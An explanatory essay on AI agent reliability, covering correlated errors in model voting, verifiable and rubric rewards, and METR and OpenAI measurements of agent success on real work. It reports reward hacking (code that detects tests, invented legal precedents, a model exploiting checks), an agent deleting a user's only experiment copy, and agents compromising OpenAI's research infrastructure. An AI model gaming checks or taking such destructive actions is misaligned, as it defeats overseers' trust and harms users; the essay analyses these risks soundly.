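*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed how the method can fail on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 13 pieces on each side, this takes 195 moves. Pushkin and Abbé again provided the strategy and asked for one move per call. Most moves were easy, but in larger puzzles OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority of five votes is right only 32% of the time.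 Because each call received only the current position, later calls could not detect an earlier mistake.

Their remedy, also called LEAD, gives the model more context when the votes disagree. The model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, so that a bad move may lead to a visible contradiction. With LEAD, o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side, compared with 11 when it made each move in isolation. Splitting a task into tiny steps protects a model from its earlier errors, but it can hide the evidence needed to correct them.

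### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In Checkers Jumping, different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed group might outvote each model's weaknesses. On questions of knowledge and judgement, their mistakes overlap much more. Researchers summarise the overlap with the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together.

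*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using several suppliers may not help much, because leading models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's models with one another.

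Adding weaker models to the panel made its votes more independent but did not always make it more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models on their own reached 93.3%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were related. Their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Kohli also found the equivalent of about two independent votes when models chose the better of two answers.

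Models' errors overlap in other fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but those that failed usually chose the same wrong option. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

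*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. If this continues, voting among models will help less as they improve, which would make the last few nines of reliability harder to reach. But faulty answer keys may exaggerate the pattern, because models that all give the right answer will be counted as sharing an error.

Choosing dissimilar models can reduce the overlap in their errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by testing how much one model's text helps a program compress another's. The most dissimilar pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

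An AI reviewer, like an AI voter, can share the misunderstanding that caused a mistake. If an agent gets 10% of invoices wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, 2% of the invoices stay wrong. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it misses that half and catches 80% of the rest, so 6% of the invoices stay wrong.

### Irreversible actions and unplanned work

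Retrying also works only if a failed attempt does no lasting harm. Researchers can reset a test computer between attempts, but an agent that tries ten times to book a flight may buy ten tickets. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as a success on the benchmark. A vote on the final result would not have prevented the loss, so the check would have to come before the deletion.

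Voting on small steps also requires somebody to divide up the work first. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their main experiment tested only the first. In early trials, they had agents propose ways to split up multiplications of large numbers and vote on the proposals, with promising results. But multiplication has a known procedure, whereas an accountant investigating why a company's cash has disappeared can't list all the steps in advance, because each discovery determines what to look at next. Two sensible plans may also have little in common, which makes votes hard to count.

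Many failures in real runs start with this kind of decision. In the desktop failures that Hu and colleagues studied, 57% of the original errors were in planning or understanding the situation, and only 19% were in carrying out an action.

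## Why do tasks that are easy to check become dependable sooner?

A task is verifiable if someone, or more often a program, can check the result quickly, cheaply and correctly. When an agent mistypes a command, the computer usually returns an error message, but when the agent plans an investigation badly, nothing visibly breaks and its developers have no easy way to find out. Developers can use a good check to train the model, software can use it to choose among several attempts, and customers can use it to decide whether to accept the work.

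### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each attempt by a fixed rule, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running tests on code. Developers have extended the method to reading text in images and counting objects, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), but it still needs a correct answer to compare with.

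A common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and the software compares each score r with the average score m of the group and its standard deviation s:

advantage = (r − m) / s

If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

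If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is 50%, 8% when p is 1% or 99%, and 0.8% when p is 99.9%. The method therefore works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time, turning capability into reliability. It becomes less efficient with each added nine of reliability, because failures become too rare to learn from.

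Cheap checks make rare failures practical to find. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time at a coding task, and a program can test each attempt for a fraction of a cent, developers can run a million attempts and collect the thousand or so that fail. If the model is equally reliable at writing legal briefs, but a lawyer needs an hour to judge each one, finding ten failures takes about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Experts can supply enough judgements to make a model much better at writing briefs, but hardly enough to remove its rarest mistakes. Slow or expensive checking is therefore a bigger obstacle to reliability than to capability.

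Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or mainly helps them find answers they could already find occasionally. They test this by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on single attempts from 20% to 80%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds on the same 90% of problems as before. The model has become more dependable, but it can't solve any more problems than before. Some experiments have found a pattern like this, while others found that training also let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Reliability improves in either case, but only on tasks that can be scored.

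### What makes a task easy to check?

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of solving a sudoku and building a website like Instagram. The website takes a team of engineers years to build, but Wei says anyone can quickly check whether it works. A visitor can do only part of that check, since they can see that photos load but not that a stranger could steal the passwords.

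Wei's "verifier's law" is a rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions. People should agree on what a good answer is, checking an answer should be fast, and it should be easy to check many answers at once. The score should have little noise, meaning that it closely follows the real quality of the answer. It should also be graded, so that a nearly right answer scores higher than a hopeless one.

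Four kinds of work meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| | Formal proof | Bug fix with tests | Legal brief | Choice of research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Often only in hindsight |
| Time to check | Seconds to minutes | Minutes | Hours for a lawyer, months for a court | Months or years |
| Cost of checking | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
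| Noise | Almost none | Some, as tests miss cases | High, as good briefs lose cases | Very high, as good ideas fail |
| Graded score | No | Partly, by tests passed | Partly, by expert marks | Hardly |

A formal proof fails the last condition because a proof with a single gap is invalid. Developers can work around this by starting with easier theorems or giving credit for intermediate results. Noise in the check is harder to work around. If the check makes random errors, for example by passing 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, right answers still score higher on average, so the model still improves, but more slowly. If the check always passes a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give that kind of answer.

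### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of a good check turning occasional success into dependable results. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small, well-tested program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, by OpenAI, dates the proof to 18 October and reports that a Lean version existed the next day. Some results are so easy to check that they hardly need Lean. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture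 concerns functions built from polynomials, and to confirm a counterexample, a reader calculates one determinant and sees that two different inputs give the same output. Tao noted that the check was extremely quick, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

A model that proves one theorem in a thousand attempts is unreliable by any of the Princeton group's measures of consistency. The results are still dependable, because the proof checker Lean rejects the 999 failures. Lean separates correct proofs from incorrect ones almost perfectly, which agents can't do when they have to judge their own confidence. The user can therefore trust a single checked proof without a long record of successes.

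Even when Lean checks a proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. An AI asked to prove a theorem about all whole numbers may be given or write a Lean statement that covers only positive ones, and Lean will accept a correct proof of that wrong statement. Checking also doesn't guarantee that the model will find an answer, only that accepted answers are right. Mathematicians can wait for a model to succeed on its thousandth attempt, but a hospital that needs a treatment plan by tonight can't, and it has no program that can check whether a plan is correct.

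### METR's tests of judgement

METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers both ends of this range. On the checkable tasks, models had the 27-hour horizons described earlier, though METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them. METR also set tasks that no program can mark, which it chose because automated AI research would require similar judgement.

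In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Such designs are hard to check because a good evaluation has to measure something important, resist cheating and distinguish between models of different ability, and the designer finds out whether it does only after people have used it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

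Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated their designs "clearly below the bar", but it rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Evidently, a design can narrowly reach METR's bar without being one METR's researchers would use.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) concludes that AI is improving far more slowly on tasks where nobody can say for sure what good work looks like. The results show that models are worse at these tasks, but they don't establish that progress is slower. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be slow or fast, depending on how far apart the two grades are and how much further "useful" lies beyond them. There are also few judgement tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult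 to establish. Forecasters have no equivalent of the time horizon to extrapolate when predicting when AI will be able to choose research directions as well as it writes code.

METR's researchers were also judging whether evaluations met their own needs. That takes knowledge an outsider might lack, so a skilled person from outside METR might do badly too. This objection applies less to the scoring of philosophical arguments, because people did the same task better.

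### Can a rubric replace an answer key?

If a task has no answer key, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria like the one a teacher uses to mark essays. Another AI model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is a weighted average:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the rubric for a legal brief gives a weight of 3 to citing the right precedents, 3 to stating the facts correctly, 2 to answering the other side's best argument and 1 to keeping within the page limit. A brief that meets every criterion except answering the other side's best argument scores 7/9, or 0.78.

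*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training with verifiable rewards is the special case of this formula in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches the known one. Moving from proofs to briefs therefore requires no new mathematics. In practice, the special case is more dependable because a program can compare two numbers without error, while a model grading a brief has to decide what counts as the other side's best argument.

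Rubrics do give a model something to learn from when every attempt fails. If a model writes eight briefs that are all too poor to file, it learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score. A rubric may score them anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, so training can compare them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea using rubrics guided by experts in the subject. The "dense" rewards in the title give frequent feedback on parts of the work, rather than a single score at the end, which is called a sparse reward.

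Evidence suggests that rubrics help, even in fields that already have answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes an experiment in which verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone. In mathematics, researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Checking only the final answer would have rewarded that reasoning. Another group used material from the web to write a separate rubric for each open-ended question.

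These experiments show that training on rubrics raises scores, but many of those scores also come from rubrics and AI judges. A model that learns what a judge scores highly will do well on a test marked by a similar judge. Marks from independent experts, or records of what happened when somebody used the work, would be much stronger evidence.

Training a model this way on work without an answer key requires AI that can write good tests and mark answers well. METR's judgement tasks asked models to do roughly those two things. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and people scored philosophical arguments better than the models did. So for now, an AI judge would give a worse training signal than a human expert on arguments like these, though it would cost far less.

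### Gaming the check

Training reinforces whatever scores well, even if it isn't what the developers wanted, a problem called reward gaming or reward hacking. Suppose a model fixes a difficult bug in one attempt out of 1,000, but in one attempt out of 100 it writes code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. Both get full marks, so about ten of every eleven attempts that training reinforces are fakes. The model learns the trick more when the real task is harder compared with the trick.

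Graded scores can make gaming worse. In an idealised model of reinforcement learning, an answer's final probability is proportional to

original probability × e^(score/b)

where a smaller b means that training moves the model further from its original behaviour. Say that an honest brief scores 0.8, while one with impressive but invented precedents fools the judge and scores 1.0. Before training, invented briefs are a thousandth as common as honest ones. If b is 0.1, training makes them 7.4 times more common relative to honest briefs, and they remain under 1%. If b is 0.02, training makes them about 22,000 times more common, and they outnumber honest briefs by 22 to 1. The judge is the same in both cases. A flaw that does no harm under light training can take over under heavy training.

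*The Verification Horizon*, by researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes a similar argument about coding agents. According to a summary of the paper, they studied four ways of constructing rewards, including tests for general coding, rubrics for the visible parts of websites, and judgements by users. They conclude that a more capable model will eventually find ways to exploit any fixed reward, so developers have to keep improving the check along with the model. If they are right, dealing with reward gaming will always take work, and more of it as models become more capable.

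Leading models exploit checks outside training, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve the published account, so METR is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem. Cheating is worse for a customer than ordinary failure, because the faulty work passes the check that should have caught it.

A proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests because it checks every step, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Developers can strengthen tests by keeping some hidden, adding new ones and having a second model look for tricks, so coding can become more dependable even if gaming never disappears. A similar improvement for legal briefs would be a program that looks up every cited case, which would remove invented precedents but not weak arguments.

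### Do the gains carry over?

The fast claim holds only if progress on checkable work spreads to the rest. Its defenders can argue that a model trained on proofs and programs learns habits that are useful everywhere, such as breaking a problem into parts, testing assumptions and going back after a mistake. Much professional work also has parts that can be checked, such as whether a brief's citations are real or whether a financial forecast eventually proves right. As models get better at judging, they can grade the next generation's work on the remaining parts, as *AI 2027* assumes.

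*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) supports part of this argument. The researchers used a verifier to label a model's own attempts at problems as right or wrong, then trained the model to tell them apart. This consistently made the model better at solving problems, but learning to solve problems did not improve its checking in the same way. Developers who want good AI judges therefore have to train them specifically to check answers, which also makes them better at solving problems. However, the labels came from a verifier, so the experiment shows that learning to check improves solving where answers are known, not that the improvement carries over from mathematics to law.

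Mathematics contest results are disputed evidence. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't mark as simply as a final number, and OpenAI said that it had used general methods. A sceptical forum comment, *But since when are math proofs, or competitive programming, considered good examples*, replies that proofs are not hard to verify. Earlier systems built only for mathematics, such as AlphaProof, had also done well on Olympiad problems, so success on them need not reflect general intelligence. And if OpenAI had trained the model on any proofs, nobody could tell whether its skill had carried over from other subjects or came from direct practice.

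The same doubt applies to the improvement METR found on evaluation design. It may have carried over from coding, or Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 on similar tasks with rubrics. The difference matters mainly for skills that models haven't been trained on. If gains carry over, a model will become dependable at many kinds of work at once, but if every field needs its own rubrics and experts, progress will look more like the field-by-field diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

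The best available evidence of limited transfer comes from within programming. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found that three had sped up, including METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, had not sped up. In WeirdML, models have only five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use external tools. A program can score the results, so by Wei's conditions the test should be a good candidate for rapid progress. Epoch suggests that progress didn't speed up because developers had not focused their training on work under such tight limits.

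If that is right, being easy to check makes fast progress on a task possible, but developers still have to train for the particular conditions, and gains may not carry over even from one kind of coding to another. The evidence is thin because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change in the trend.

Slow feedback may be harder to overcome than the lack of an answer key. In a year, a model can run a one-minute test more than 500,000 times in a row. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, a year allows only two rounds. Running many projects in parallel gives more results per round, but the second round can't begin until the first has finished. Developers could instead train a judge to predict from early signs which projects will succeed, but they would need a large record of past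 projects and their outcomes, and the judge's predictions would be least dependable for ideas unlike any in the record.

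## Do benchmark gains carry over to messy real work?

Most work is very unlike a test. Transformer points out that people often share METR's graph of time horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, but this assumes that agents do about as well at work as in tests.

A benchmark task might give an agent a clear description of a bug in a billing program and a copy of the code, then use hidden tests to check its fix. At a real company, the same job may start with a customer emailing to say that an invoice looks wrong. The agent has to find out which invoice the customer means, notice that a colleague is rewriting the same part of the program, and work out whether the accounts department relies on the current behaviour. Work like this is messy, meaning its goals are unclear, information is missing, feedback is slow, or other people and systems react to what the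 agent does.

An agent that fails a benchmark task loses a point, and software resets the computer before the next attempt. In real work, a failure can do lasting damage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

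Real work has some advantages for an agent, though. A colleague can answer its questions and correct it halfway through a job, which most benchmarks don't allow.

### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for an effect of messiness in their 2025 data. They scored the longer tasks by how many of 16 features common in real work they had, such as a chance of irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, or no explanation of what counts as success. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

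Agents did worse on messy tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, so an agent that completed 60% of tasks with an average messiness score would complete about 36% of equally long tasks that scored three points higher.

For forecasts, the trend matters more than the size of the messiness penalty. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, they found that models had improved at similar rates on both, and they saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If that pattern holds, messiness delays dependable work by a fixed time, much as requiring 80% success does, and one of the main arguments for the slow claim fails.

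METR had no tasks with messiness scores above 8, so the pattern may not hold for much messier work. Extending the straight line to a research paper would lower the success rate by 47 points if the paper scored 9 and by more than 90 if it scored 15. Those figures are too extreme to be useful predictions, but they show how far ordinary research is from anything METR had tested. METR's 2026 tasks in evaluation design and philosophical argument are closer to ordinary research. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed the move towards open-ended tasks, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, and thought researchers still had much more to do.

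### Would anyone accept the code?

METR has also tested whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. In August 2025 it gave 18 tasks from two open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it was ready to merge into the main version of the program. Some of it lacked documentation or tests of its own, and some was hard to read or maintain. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the code that had passed, about a third of the time people took to do the whole task.

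A larger METR study followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, acceptance was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

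Acceptance also rose by 9.6 points less per year than the benchmark scores did. The slow claim predicts this sort of result, since a model can learn to pass tests without learning what maintainers want. But METR considered the difference in trend only suggestive. The agents also had only one chance to submit their code, while human contributors normally get comments and revise. The study therefore shows how often maintainers would accept an agent's first draft, and some rejected changes might have needed only a short round of revision.

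### Trials with developers and freelance projects

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading, correcting or discarding the rest.

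That slowdown does not describe current tools. In the follow-up study, which METR discussed in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that the raw data probably understate the speedup.

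The main problem was that some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. If AI helped most on the tasks they held back, the trial would understate its benefit. Many developers also now run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time one task takes no longer measures how much work they get done. METR judged that this kind of trial had become unreliable and began looking at alternatives, such as analysing transcripts of agents' work.

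Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how useful agents are to people who check their work. The move from a slowdown to a speed-up is good evidence that benchmark gains carry over to real projects, but it doesn't show that agents could handle those projects unsupervised.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents with no one checking their work before they submit it. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at first, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.5,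 which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 3.75%.

These scores predate the leading models of late 2026 by about a year, so they are weak evidence about what agents can do now. They also don't separate the effect of messiness from other causes of failure. Many projects involve 3D models, audio or video, which agents of that time handled badly even when the brief was clear, so a failure may reflect trouble with a file format rather than with vague instructions. The index also doesn't let agents ask the client questions, which freelancers do all the time.

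### What agents achieve inside OpenAI

The largest body of evidence on unscripted work comes from OpenAI's analysis of the tasks its own researchers give to coding agents. Somebody needed these tasks done, in a large and changing codebase, so they are messier than almost any benchmark. They are also the work on which the fast-takeover view depends.

For the September report, OpenAI measured success using an AI classifier that went through researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would take a person, and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the sample leans towards work that is relatively easy to check. Success generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

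OpenAI changed the method for its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which appeared in November, and gave estimates for success without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the odds of success almost tripled on the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold on the longer ones. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. They were still far from dependable, failing or needing help more than half the time on both shorter and longer tasks.

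The kind of task mattered more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures, because the 75% includes tasks the agent finished after someone stepped in. On the longest tasks, agents succeeded alone 35% of the time. If more than half of the successes on those tasks still needed an intervention in October, agents would have completed over 70% of them when helped ones are counted. This is only a rough estimate because the method changed. The 79% may overstate the agents' ability, because if most training runs have no problems,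 an agent can often be right by reporting none.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in success rates since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. The effect could be large. If all tasks were like serving code, agents would succeed on 25% of them. If monitoring then grew to 39% of tasks, the success rate would rise to 46% with the same agents. This example is artificial because most research tasks are neither kind, but OpenAI did see a notable increase in monitoring work between January and August. The choice of tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer work, and if they save the hardest problems for the newest agents, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

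Researchers' behaviour suggests that the agents are valuable despite their failures. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Researchers have also stopped asking each other for some kinds of help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

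The same researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", plausible-looking work of poor quality that someone has to sort through. The Rundown AI compares this with OpenAI's 6 October release of mathematical results from an internal model, though a flawed experiment can be much harder to spot than the sign error in those results. The error had undermined an argument on which other work depended. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of it and revised fourteen more.

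### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI data, along with figures from Google, to test forecasts based on METR's horizons. He inferred each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compared it with the length of the tasks the model completes inside the company that made it. The inferred 80% horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

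Naam also argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. For the best model of any company on 1 September, he infers an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate of Google's (about 9 minutes).

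Google's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some components are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

Twelve minutes may seem hard to reconcile with agents that complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours. But METR's logistic curve, fitted to the middle of OpenAI's two groups of tasks, gives a similar answer:

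| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. If that were right, it would match what the slow claim predicts. It would also differ from METR's benchmark, where the two horizons have grown together.

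But the 80% figures are very sensitive to small changes in the data. Neither group of tasks has a success rate near 80%, so the curve has to extend well beyond the data. If agents had completed 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have more than doubled to 36 minutes, even though the agents would have done worse. The same oddity appeared in METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6. Data on tasks shorter than two hours would make the estimate more reliable, but the slope will remain uncertain because it depends on an AI classifier's guesses about how long tasks take humans.

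A constant gap, even a large one, would also undermine fast forecasts less than Naam's ratios suggest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach a given horizon in real research about 18 months after they reach it on the benchmark. The forecasts would be badly wrong only if the gap kept growing.

### How much of the gap is real?

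Naam lists, among the responses he received, the objection that the Epoch index may not be the best measure. He infers his horizons from benchmark scores rather than measuring them directly. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that such scores can tell us which of two models is better but not how many times better, because a small increase in score could reflect a very large gain in real ability or almost none. If Lewis is right, benchmark scores lack the information needed to convert them into hours.

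The conversion can be checked against METR's measurements. The 50% horizon of 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 2.7 to 5.4 hours. Naam's 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is roughly five to ten times as long. OpenAI's 12 minutes is therefore 13 to 27 times shorter than METR's horizon, rather than the 133 times implied by Naam's figure. The more careful ratio of 33, which uses the models running inside OpenAI, is much closer to this range and is the better figure to quote.

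METR and OpenAI may also be measuring task length differently. METR times newcomers to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a task it rates at 12 minutes could take one of METR's newcomers about 1 to 3.5 hours. At 50% success, where the data are firmer, METR's horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's internal horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, and a difference in familiarity could explain the whole gap.

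This would explain the gap, but it wouldn't make the forecasts right. *AI 2027* is about replacing researchers who know their company's code well, so its forecast would need horizons measured in those researchers' hours. Converting the horizons from newcomers' hours to theirs would push the dates back by 8 to 15 months at the current rate. The AI Futures Project made a separate allowance for differences between METR's tasks and real work, and the OpenAI data can help check whether that allowance was large enough.

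Real work also includes impossible tasks. METR removes broken tasks from its benchmark, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to run an experiment without permission to use the data it needs. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, it achieves that only on tasks a quarter as long as its true 80% horizon. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80% overall.

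Classifier errors have a similar effect. If the classifier misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent has to succeed 87.5% of the time to score 80%, while an agent that succeeds 50% of the time still scores 50%. Both problems therefore shrink the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. They may explain much of why Naam's ratios are so high.

Real work includes impossible requests, though, and a good employee responds by saying what is wrong. An agent that does this has behaved reliably, even if the classifier records a failure. Success rates alone can't distinguish it from an unreliable agent that invents a fix for a nonexistent bug, and the difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

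Changes in what researchers delegate could make the gap grow, but a fixed share of impossible tasks or a fixed difference in hours could not, because each shortens the internal horizon by the same proportion at every date. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them vaguer and harder requests that would still take a person three hours, the measured horizon will stand still while the agents improve. OpenAI could test for this by giving its October agents a random sample of the requests researchers made in March. Until somebody runs such a test, Naam's evidence that the gap exists is considerably stronger than his evidence that it is growing.

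Naam's main omission is Anthropic. He uses little of its data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and critics have suggested to him that Anthropic may be far ahead. Some benchmark evidence supports this. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's did, and that Anthropic is now improving faster. But this evidence also comes from benchmarks, and the dispute is about whether benchmarks reflect real work.

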